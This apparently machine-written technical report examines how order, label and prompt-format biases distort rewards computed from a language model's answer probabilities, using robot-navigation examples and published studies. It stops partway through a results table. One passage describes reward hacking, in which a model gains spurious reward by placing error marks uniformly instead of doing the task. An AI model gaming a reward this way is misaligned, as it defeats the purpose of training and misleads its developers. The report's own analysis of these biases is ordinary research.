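# Order, label and prompt-format biases when a language model's answer probabilities are used as rewards

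## How answer probabilities become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. For a board game or a sum with a known answer, a short program can compute the reward. For a question such as whether a robot behaved sensibly near water, there is often no such program, and paying people to grade every action is expensive. One alternative is to describe the situation to a language model, ask it a question with a fixed set of answers, and read off the probability it gives each answer. A formula then turns these probabilities into a reward. Here, the language model is the *scorer*, and the system that learns from the reward is the *agent*.

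The probabilities also depend on the order of the answers, the letter or word that stands for each one, and the prompt's formatting, none of which has anything to do with the agent's conduct. An agent that learns from the reward can learn from these irrelevant differences too.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, groups the rewards in current language-model training by source: rules or automatic checks, models trained on preference data, and language models that act as judges. Rewards made from answer probabilities mostly belong in the last group, but they overlap with rewards from trained models when a developer uses a judge's answers as training data.

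### Reading probabilities off a language model

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its vocabulary usually holds between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The model first computes a raw score for each token, called a *logit*. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities sum to one.

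To get a verdict, the developer writes a prompt that breaks off exactly where the answer should begin, for instance after the word "Judgment:", and looks up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the possible answers. The model need not write anything. Suppose that it gives 0.30 to "Good", 0.10 to "Bad" and the remaining 0.60 to everything else, such as "The" or a line break. The developer can use the two raw numbers as they are, or discard the rest of the vocabulary and rescale, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. In symbols, with f for the logits,

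P(option i) = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j),

where the sum runs over the options only. These rescaled numbers are what *option probabilities* usually means. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) applies the formula to a set of rating tokens, multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the products. Most of the rewards described below are variations on that recipe: assign a value to each option, then take the average weighted by probability.

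In the example, "Good" minus "Bad" is 0.20 with raw probabilities and 0.50 after rescaling. If a small change to the prompt makes the model more likely to open with "The", the raw difference shrinks towards zero even though the ratio of "Good" to "Bad" has not changed. Rescaling fixes this, but it hides how little probability the options hold. When they hold only a thousandth of the total, the rescaled figures look as reliable as any others, even though they come from the far tail of the model's predictions.

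Rescaling does not change the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities, because it divides both probabilities by the same total. In the example, the log-odds are log(0.30/0.10), about 1.1, before and after rescaling. They also equal the difference between the two options' logits, which makes them the natural scale for adding and subtracting biases.

Some designs instead reward the logarithm of a single probability. The logarithm has no lower limit, so one firm rejection can outweigh many mild approvals. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) study related methods that reward a model for the probability it gives to a known reference answer. On long answers, the plain probability was so close to zero that training stalled, while the log-probability still gave a usable signal. These methods have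 no verdict or list of options, so option order cannot affect them.

### States, policies and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in a *state* at each step, for example a square on a grid, and takes an *action*. The environment responds with a new state and a *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which generally gives a probability for each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. The agent's objective is the expected sum of discounted rewards over the episode. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now counts for about 0.59.

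*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model can be either the agent in this loop or part of the environment. A scorer is part of the environment and supplies some or all of the reward. The agent may be a small network that steers a robot, or a second language model. When the agent is a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, when the text is complete. A gridworld agent may instead receive a score at every step, in which case the same scoring error adds up over the steps.

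### Verdicts, choices and distilled preferences

The most direct way to get a reward is to have a language model judge one state or one piece of work. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate a text from 1 to 10. They rescaled the probabilities of the ten score tokens, computed the average score Σ i·P(i), and mapped it to between −1 and 1. They used the result as the reward to train the agent, which was also a language model.

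A language model can also act as a *pairwise judge*, choosing between two candidates, one of which has to come first in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed their model two summaries, took the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", and applied softmax to get a preference such as 0.6 to 0.4. With this method, the model doesn't have to keep an absolute scale consistent from one text to the next. But to get a reward for a single response, the designer has to provide another response to compare it with. *GRAM* (2025) compares each new response with a reference response and uses the probability of the label that marks the new one as better.

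The third route collects many choices and trains a *reward model* on them, a network that gives a single number to a single candidate. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))),

and training adjusts r until these probabilities match the collected preferences. Motif, a system for the computer game NetHack, got its rewards this way. Adding 10 to every r leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that only differences between such rewards carry meaning and that the absolute value is not a probability of anything. The finished reward model sees no labels and no order. If the judge favored whichever candidate came first, that preference has already gone into the training data.

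The evidence is mixed on whether direct scores or distilled preferences make the better reward. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) trained agents purely on rewards from language models in four domains: web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and the robot-control suite MetaWorld. Only distilled preferences gave a usable reward in all four. Direct scores came close on the web tasks and fell well behind on NetHack, but these scores were numbers that the model wrote out, not averages over probabilities. Lee and colleagues did use probabilities, and direct scores did better in their summarization test. With the same small scorer in both cases, human raters preferred the agent trained on direct scores to the one trained on a distilled reward model 60% of the time.

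### An early case: Language Model Priors

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, set out to give learning algorithms some of the common sense that language models pick up from text. Their scorer was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, tuned to follow instructions. For reinforcement learning they kept the task's own reward r(s, a), for state s and action a, and added the scorer's judgment of the same state and action:

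new reward = r(s, a) + P(good) − P(bad).

The two probabilities are raw next-token probabilities. "Neutral" counts as zero, and so does every other token in the vocabulary.

The formula was tested on Island Navigation, a small grid from the test suite *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent is a robot that has to cross an island to a goal square. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The agent receives its distance from the nearest water as side information, but the task reward contains no penalty for entering the water. An agent that knows nothing about robots and water can discover the danger only by entering the water.

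In the first two sentences of the prompt, Choi and colleagues introduced a series of judgments about a navigation robot and specified that the robot was not waterproof. They then gave three examples, in which entering a blank square was judged Neutral, entering one with a pit Bad, and entering one with money Good. The last entry described the robot entering a square at some distance from water and left the judgment blank. They put the four possible distances into words, so four prompts determined the entire added reward.

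| Distance from water | Wording in the prompt | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | −1 |
| 1 | close to | −0.3 |
| 2 | neither close nor far from | 0.6 |
| 3 | far from | 0.95 |

They then trained a standard deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action, for 100,000 steps with and without the added reward, using 10 random seeds. The added reward reduced the number of times the agent entered the water during training from 8278 ± 1079 (about once every 12 steps) to 2917 ± 85 (about once every 34). Both agents ended with the optimal policy, so the only benefit was fewer accidents during training.

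The result is good evidence that a few sentences of description can replace a hand-written penalty, but weaker evidence about the quality of the scores. The comparison was with no added reward, and almost any number that rose with distance from water would probably have reduced the count. The prompt's example labels a blank square Neutral, yet a square "neither close nor far from" water earned 0.6, well above Neutral. GPT-3 may have scored distance from water as good, or it may have favored "Good" because that was the last judgment in the prompt. The experiment used one prompt with its examples in one order, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

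With this addition, the agent also receives a reward at every step for its current state, which can in principle change which policy is best. Choi and colleagues mention the standard remedy, potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the score without changing the best policy.

### Rewards of this kind in 2025 and 2026

Scoring models now often take images and video as input, whereas GPT-3 needed a written description of the scene. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show a vision-language model a video of a robot arm, state that the video completes a given task, and use the log-probability of "True" as the score. Repeating this for longer and longer stretches of the video gives a curve of progress. On 497 successful recordings, the curve from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, followed the order of the frames with a rank correlation of 0.942, where 1 is perfect. An earlier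 method that had the same model write out progress figures reached 0.316. The model's probabilities evidently contained information about progress that was lost when it had to write out a number. Chen and colleagues used the scores to weight recorded demonstrations for a robot to imitate. This demands less of the scores than reinforcement learning does, because the robot never searches for behavior that scores well.

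Developers also train models specifically to act as scorers. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on a reasoning model, describes a judge trained on human preferences to compare two responses. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, the reward is the judge's probability of "YES" or "NO". The report credits this method with steadier training, possibly because such a judge produces fewer extreme scores. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for image generation. Its scorer, in sizes up to 26 billion parameters, learns to answer whether one image is better than another. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes" when comparing a generated image with a strong reference image.

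For agents that act in many steps, one question about the whole task is often too coarse. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) breaks a web task into a checklist. At each step, a trained scorer writes feedback on the agent's action, and the reward is P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress"), averaged over the checklist. When these scores guided a search over possible actions, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed 34.55% of the tasks in a standard test, 10.9 percentage points more than when GPT-4o-mini also did the scoring.

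Judge models now commonly write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The judges described in *Reward Auditor* (2025) write an explanation first, and the reward is the log-probability of the letter "A" at the end. Wu and colleagues put the verdict first to save time when training the image generator. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which compares images of an agent's progress, asking for an explanation before the label raised accuracy on a soccer task from 0.65 to 0.80 but lowered it on a sweeping task from 0.79 to 0.61.

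Distillation has moved from whole answers to single steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a "+" or "−" after each step of a mathematical argument, read off the probabilities of the two symbols, rescale them to sum to one, and train a reward model to find the first wrong step without any human labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored about 4 points higher on average over three mathematics tests than the same model trained on checked final answers. Reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, became rarer but did not disappear. When the researchers scored several arguments in one prompt, marking the first error at the same place in every argument could make the score spuriously high, wherever the real errors were. They had to add a correction for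 this bias, which is of the kind this report covers.

### Three biases in one question

A scorer might receive this question: "The robot is not waterproof. It has moved to a square next to the water. Was the move good or bad?" The options are labeled A and B, and the reward is P(good) − P(bad).

*Position bias* is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. *Label bias*, which some papers call token bias, is a preference for a label, such as the letter A or the word "Yes", whatever it stands for. In an invented scorer with both biases, the content of the question favors "bad" by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, and an option gains 0.6 from being listed first rather than second and 0.4 from being labeled A rather than B. These effects simply add together in this example, but they need not in real models.

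| First in the list | Second in the list | Log-odds of bad over good | P(bad) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. good | B. bad | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B. bad | A. good | 1.2 | 0.77 | −0.54 |
| B. good | A. bad | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.38 |
| A. bad | B. good | 2.0 | 0.88 | −0.76 |

The robot has done the same thing in every row, but the reward ranges from zero to a heavy penalty. The first and second rows differ only in the order of the answers, with each answer keeping its letter, so the gap of 1.2 is position bias. The first and third rows differ only in which letter each answer has, so the gap of 0.8 is label bias. Most prompts always list A before B, so swapping the answers changes both their positions and their letters, as between the first and last rows. The combined effect is called *selection bias*. Lee and colleagues found position bias in their own judges, worst in the smaller ones,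 and averaged each preference over both orders.

*Format sensitivity* is a change in the option probabilities when the prompt's wording, layout or examples change but its meaning does not. For example, "Was the move good or bad?" might become "Rate the move: good / bad". The effect can be large. Chen and colleagues kept the question and videos the same but wrapped the prompt in a chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The average rank correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B.

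A mistaken common-sense judgment is a different kind of error. Suppose the scorer has learned to associate the water's edge with pleasant places, so that the content of the question favors "good" by 1.0. The four log-odds in the table become −2.0, −0.8, −1.2 and 0.0. They still vary with order and label, but their average is −1.0, an error that reshuffling cannot correct. Such mistakes are most likely where the agent's world differs from the one the scorer has read about. Klissarov and colleagues had language models pick which of two observations would follow from an action, and accuracy was poor in several of their environments. They then trained the models further on data from the environment, which supplies the missing knowledge.

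The two kinds of error are hardest to tell apart when the answer word is itself the label, as in the robot prompt of Choi and colleagues. That prompt has no list to reorder and no letters to swap, so a constant bias toward the word "Good" looks the same as a favorable judgment of the square. *VLAW* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a current robot system, whose scorer output "yes" for too many failed attempts. The system therefore counted an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. This threshold cut false positives substantially, and it works whether the excess came from a bias toward the word or a misreading of the video.

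## Choosing the wording, answer format and labels

A developer can choose among three answer formats for a question about the robot's move, and each has its own errors. The developer can list "A. good" and "B. bad" in the prompt, so that the reward comes from the probabilities of the two letters. The developer can also ask for the word itself, "good" or "bad", or write each option as a full phrase, such as "a move that put the robot at risk", and compute the probability of the whole phrase.

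### Letters, words and full phrases

The probability of a phrase y with n tokens, given the prompt x, is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1}).

A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so longer phrases tend to score lower whatever their meaning. If each token had a probability of 0.5, a phrase of two tokens would score 0.25 and one of five tokens 0.03. The usual remedy, *length normalization*, divides the phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens.

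That average can overcorrect. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used LLaMA-7B to choose an agent's actions by the probability of descriptions such as "pick up the tomato". The tokenizer split "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first piece usually had a probability of 0 to 20%, and the second, given the first, had 90 to 99%. If those probabilities are 10% and 95%, the whole word has a probability of 9.5%, but the geometric average per token is 31%, so splitting the word about triples its score.

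Tan and colleagues therefore also tried dividing by the number of words. In two cooking tasks and two household tasks, the agent with per-word scores learned the best policy every time. With no normalization, it learned quickly at first in three of the tasks and then suddenly got worse. With per-token scores, it learned more slowly in the cooking tasks. In these experiments, the probabilities set the agent's policy and the environment supplied the reward. A reward made from phrase probabilities would have the same length errors, and there would be no outside reward to correct them.

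Full phrases also suffer from surface form competition, in which different wordings of one answer share a fixed total of probability but the developer reads off only one of them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is the right idea but is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" gets only what is left, so "puddle" can beat it. The paper's remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", so that a rare wording no longer counts against an option. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, in percent, on three multiple-choice tests.

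| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by default probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Each method wins once, so a developer who scores full phrases has to test the methods on the task at hand.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out a cost of the division: an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score. They also worked out when competition can matter at all. Let M be the total probability of the listed options. Other wordings can hold at most 1 − M, so they cannot change which option wins as long as

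1 − M < P(best option) − P(second-best option).

If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, the missing 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, and the choice is safe.

A reward, however, depends on the size of the gap as well as on which option wins. In the same example the difference is 0.20, but it could be anything from 0.10 to 0.30 depending on which option the missing probability belongs to. The error can also depend on what the agent does. Suppose a hypothetical scorer gives "Good" 0.20 and "Bad" 0.50 for a move next to the water, and "Good" 0.05, "Bad" 0.30 and "Dangerous" 0.60 for a move into the water. Then P(good) − P(bad) is −0.30 for the first move and −0.25 for the second, so the worse move gets the smaller penalty. Rescaling corrects the order here (−0.43 and −0.71), but only because "Good" fell by a larger proportion than "Bad".

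Showing the options in the prompt removes most of the competition. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options without the question raised M from 0 to 67% on average, and adding the question raised it only about 3 points more. With a lettered list and one worked example, M was close to 100% in all six models. Higher M did not always bring higher accuracy. Two models trained only to predict text, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when the prompt did not show the options. The strongest models, which were also trained to follow instructions, needed the options in the prompt, and dividing by the default probability generally made them less accurate. Most scorers today are *instruction-tuned* too, which favors showing the list and not dividing.

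Listing the options then introduces position bias and label bias. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) compared scoring methods on 11 models, mostly from 2023. Scoring the option letters gave the highest accuracy but the strongest selection bias. Scoring each option's text without showing the list nearly eliminated selection bias but lowered accuracy. As a compromise, they recommend showing the list and scoring each option's text with length normalization. For one-word options such as "good" and "bad", this means listing both words and comparing their probabilities, so a bias toward either word remains in the score.

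### Spaces, capitals and probability outside the options

Language models treat "A" and " A" (with a space in front) as different tokens. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the usual next token is " A". If the developer types a space after the colon, the space becomes a separate token and the letter has to follow without one. Published evaluations use both formats. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares them on 15 open models. On MMLU, every model was more accurate with the token that includes the space, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The largest difference on any test was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag.

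Calibration matters as much as accuracy for a reward, because the reward is computed from the probability itself. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error groups answers by probability and averages the gap between each group's mean probability and its share of correct answers. Reading the token with the space reduced this error from 2.6 to 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.4 to 1.7 for Gemma 3 4B, both base models trained only to predict text. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B had an error of about 20 points with either token, and the error of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.9. Choosing the right token is therefore worthwhile, but an instruction-tuned model's probabilities can still be poorly calibrated.

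Digit labels can avoid the problem. Llama 3.1 always splits " 1" into a space and "1", so both conventions end on the same token, and they gave identical results. A more general solution is to add up the probabilities, not the log probabilities, of a label's variants. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does this for "red", "Red" and both forms with a leading space, and *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) does it for "Yes" with and without the space.

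Even then, the answer options may receive little of the model's total probability. The instruction-tuned models in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* put almost all their probability on the expected words, but the requested format can prevent this. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked Microsoft's Phi-4 to answer with a JSON object, and 85.3% of the replies opened with the marks that introduce a block of code. A developer who read the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the start of the reply would have been comparing two improbable tokens.

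*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows how improbable a usable first token can be. When the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B replied to school mathematics problems, its most likely first token had an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Forcing the reply to begin with one of the less likely tokens barely changed how often the final answer was right. First-token probabilities in such a model can therefore reflect habits of phrasing more than quality. Something similar may explain why a chat template did so much harm to Chen and colleagues' robot-video scores, if the template made another opening more likely than "True".

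### Layout and wording

In early work, Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the separators, capitalization and spacing in prompts and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Sadrieh (2026) reviews these results in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

Large gaps persist in later models. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, the accuracy gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33% with "?" to 79% with "@". Its average over all the characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so a few bad characters account for much of that range. On commonsense questions, the gap grew with model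 size, from 29 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 40 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples improved accuracy, by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

Other changes have little effect, though it is hard to tell from reading a prompt which changes will matter. *PromptPrism* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between separators in its tests. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", the ranking of their models hardly changed. But in *Mind the Gap*, putting the options before the question instead of after it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 64% to 48%.

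Part of the dispute is about what these gaps measure. Mehta asked four models the same questions in five answer formats. The gap between the best and worst format, averaged over seven tests, was 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Phi-4. Most of the difference came from replies that the grading program could not read, such as Phi-4's code blocks, rather than from wrong answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, wrote 12 templates for the same questions and graded the results in two ways. When they compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a school science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and a second language model checked it, the standard deviation fell to half a point. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of the grading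 method. This is reassuring for anyone measuring a model's knowledge, but it is a problem for reward designers, who compute the reward by comparing the options' probabilities and so would train the agent on any artifact in them.

Written answers are also less stable than the averages suggest. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions, while the rest were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These changes mostly cancel out in an average over many questions.

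Sadrieh measured this directly in four models and found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a phrasing that helps on one question hurts on another. On two of the tests the share was above 70%. This is worse for a reward than a uniform shift. A developer could subtract a shift that made every move look better by the same amount, but a phrasing that makes some moves look better and others worse can reverse the order of two moves, and no single correction will restore it.

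### Worked examples in the prompt

Many prompts include a few solved examples before the real case. These show the scorer which answers the developer expects, but they can also bias it toward some answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied this bias in GPT-3. Changing only the order of four example film reviews moved a small version's accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%.

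They traced the instability to three biases. *Majority-label bias* favors the most frequent answer among the examples. *Recency bias* favors answers near the end of the examples, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. *Common-token bias* favors words common in the training text. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

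Together, these biases usually caused a simple shift in the answer probabilities. With "N/A" in place of a review, one prompt gave "Positive" a probability of 62% when it should have given 50%, and contextual calibration uses this figure to correct the scores. Recency bias could explain the suspected lean toward "Good" in Choi and colleagues' island prompt, but majority-label bias could not, because each label appeared once.

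It is less certain how much of this remains in current models. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families with two worked examples in the prompt. On yes/no questions, they found a moderate preference for "No" across the models. Larger models were generally less biased than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less biased than base models. On a balanced set of reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version about 63%. Instruction tuning hardly helped on another task, where the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another and the labels were 0, 1 and 2. The models still preferred certain answers when given examples, but these results don't show how much of that preference the examples caused.

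Alzahrani and colleagues tried to isolate one such cause by giving five examples whose correct answer was always in the same position. They report that accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points. That overstates the effect, because the baseline appears to cover all 57 MMLU subjects and the test only three hard ones. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 62% to between 35% and 43%, but it had scored only 39% on three such subjects with no examples. They also found that examples that were trivially easy or on a different subject had little effect on model rankings and reduced selection bias compared with no examples. Examples seem to help largely by showing the answer format, so they need not resemble the cases the scorer will judge. Neutral examples also carry less risk of teaching the scorer that moves near water are usually bad.

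### The first token and the written answer

An option's probability predicts only how the scorer would begin its answer, and the full answer might be different. The scorer might start with "A" because it is about to write "A robot should avoid water", or put some probability on "B" but decline to answer when allowed to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the most probable label with the written answer and concludes that the label badly misrepresents the answer in instruction-tuned models, especially where they are likely to refuse. The label was also more sensitive to the prompt's format and showed more selection bias. *Look at the Text* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, except that in Mistral, where the label and the written answer agreed, both were about equally robust. Checking whether the two agree is therefore an easy way to test a scorer and prompt.

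Despite these results, option probabilities can still be a better choice than the written answer. The written answer is usually a bare verdict, so if two moves are both judged "bad", a developer can't tell which was worse. Option probabilities can preserve such differences, as they did for the robot videos of Chen and colleagues.

Letting the scorer reason before it answers changes the probabilities themselves. In *Mind the Gap*, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 64% to 70%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.5 to 3.75 points. A likely reason is that the reasoning settles the matter before the label comes. If r stands for a reasoning text, the option probability is really an average over all the texts that the scorer might write:

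P(option | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(option | x, r).

Once the model has written reasoning that ends in a verdict on the move, its probability for each answer is close to 0 or 1. If 70% of the possible reasoning texts end in "bad" and the rest in "good", the reward P(good) − P(bad) should be −0.4, but a single run gives roughly −1 or +1, with a standard deviation of 0.92. Averaging eight runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.32 but takes eight times the compute. Reasoning before answering is worthwhile if it makes the verdicts more accurate on the task, but the image comparisons in *VLM-AR3L* showed that it does not always do so.

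### Choosing a format and keeping paraphrases

For an instruction-tuned scorer, this evidence supports the following procedure.

1. List the options in the prompt after the description of the move, and label them with letters or digits. Labels carry more selection bias than full text, but the developer can reassign them, unlike answer words, and average the results.
2. Have the scorer write out its answer to about 50 questions and note how the replies begin. If they open with a fixed phrase or mark, add it to the end of the prompt so that the label comes next. Add up the label's forms with and without a space.
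3. Record the total probability of the options on every question. Reject a format if the missing probability often exceeds the gap between the two best options. With a lettered list and two worked examples, the instruction-tuned models of Wiegreffe and colleagues had this problem on at most 5% of questions.
4. Compare the remaining formats on one or two hundred moves that people have judged, including pairs that differ only slightly. Choose the format that ranks the pairs best and whose labels agree with the written answers.
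5. Fix the prompt before estimating any correction for bias. When Bhatt and Ivanova moved a correction from one prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases.

A base model calls for a different format: full phrases, no list, and division by the default probability.

The developer should also write about a dozen paraphrases and set them aside. Hua and colleagues give some support for this number, having found that 12 templates gave nearly the same spread on one test as more than 100. Some paraphrases should change only the wording ("Did the robot make a good move or a bad one?"), others only the separators and capitals, the type of label or the order of the worked examples. All must keep the meaning of the question. "Was the move safe or unsafe?" changes the meaning of "Was the move good or bad?", since a safe move can still lead away from the goal.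 The developer should not use these paraphrases to choose the prompt, because they are needed later to check whether the trained agent still scores well when the question is worded in ways it was not trained on.

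## Measuring the effect of option order and labels

A developer can measure how much a reward depends on the order of the options by scoring the same moves with the options in two different orders. There are several ways to summarize the differences in a single figure, and they can give conflicting results.

### Three measures on a toy table

In this example, an invented scorer judges four moves of the island robot. The letters stay in alphabetical order, so the test measures selection bias as a whole.

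| Move | Right answer | P(good), "A. good, B. bad" | P(good), "A. bad, B. good" | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the water | good | 0.90 | 0.60 | good both times |
| Two squares from the water | good | 0.52 | 0.46 | changes |
| Next to the water | bad | 0.65 | 0.35 | changes |
| Into the water | bad | 0.10 | 0.04 | bad both times |

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the preferred option changes when only the order changes. Here it is 50%. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and accuracy under any two of the tested orders cannot differ by more than the flip rate. But the flip rate ignores the size of each change. The reward P(good) − P(bad) for the move away from the water drops from 0.80 to 0.20 without a flip, while a smaller drop from 0.04 to −0.08 for the move two squares from the water counts as one.

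The *spread of recall* comes from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). A label's recall is the scorer's accuracy on questions whose right answer has that label, and the spread is the standard deviation of recall across the labels. Over both orders, the toy scorer is right in all four cases with the right answer at A and in two of the four with it at B, so the recalls are 100% and 50% and the spread is 25 points. Comparing the recalls shows which label the scorer favors, but this requires knowing the correct answers, and opposite preferences on different questions cancel out. For example, if the two probabilities for the second move were swapped, the scorer would prefer B on that move. Both recalls would then be 75% and the spread would be zero, even though the scorer's choice would still flip on half the moves.

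Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, propose a measure that uses the probabilities themselves and needs no correct answers. For a question with n options, their Permutation Bias Metric is

B = (1/n) Σ_i Var_π [P(option i | order π)],

the variance of each option's probability over all possible orders, averaged over the options and then over the questions. With two options, the variance is the square of half the difference between the two orders. That is 0.0225 for the moves away from and next to the water, 0.0009 for the other two, and 0.0117 on average. The square root is about 0.11, and because the reward equals 2 × P(good) − 1, the typical error in the reward is twice that, about 0.22.

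This metric is the most useful of the three for a reward, but it doesn't measure the direction of the bias or whether answers are correct. A scorer that gave every option the same probability on every question would get zero, the best possible score. Guda and colleagues had to guard against that when they used the metric to train models. The metric also treats the second and fourth moves alike, although the log-odds shift by 0.24 in one and 0.98 in the other. A developer whose reward is a log-probability should compute the variance of the log-probabilities instead.

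Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out how the number of flips relates to the preference for particular labels. Suppose that every option appears equally often in every place. A question with a stable answer then contributes equally to all the labels, so only the flipping questions can make the totals uneven. It follows that

spread of label shares = flip rate × skew,

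where the skew is the standard deviation of the label shares among flipping questions only. In the toy table, A receives six of the eight answers, so the shares are 75% and 25% and their spread is 0.25. The flipping questions put all their answers on A, so the skew is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Many flips with a mild preference for one label can produce the same spread as a few flips with a strong preference. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both factors along with accuracy. A correction can remove most of the preference for one letter and leave the flip rate almost unchanged.

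### The founding study

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on the question sets MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (five options per question). The models were OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families. For the open models, they took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, the same method used in a letter-based reward.

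In their best-known experiment, they moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. A model that chose by content would have kept the same accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
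| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

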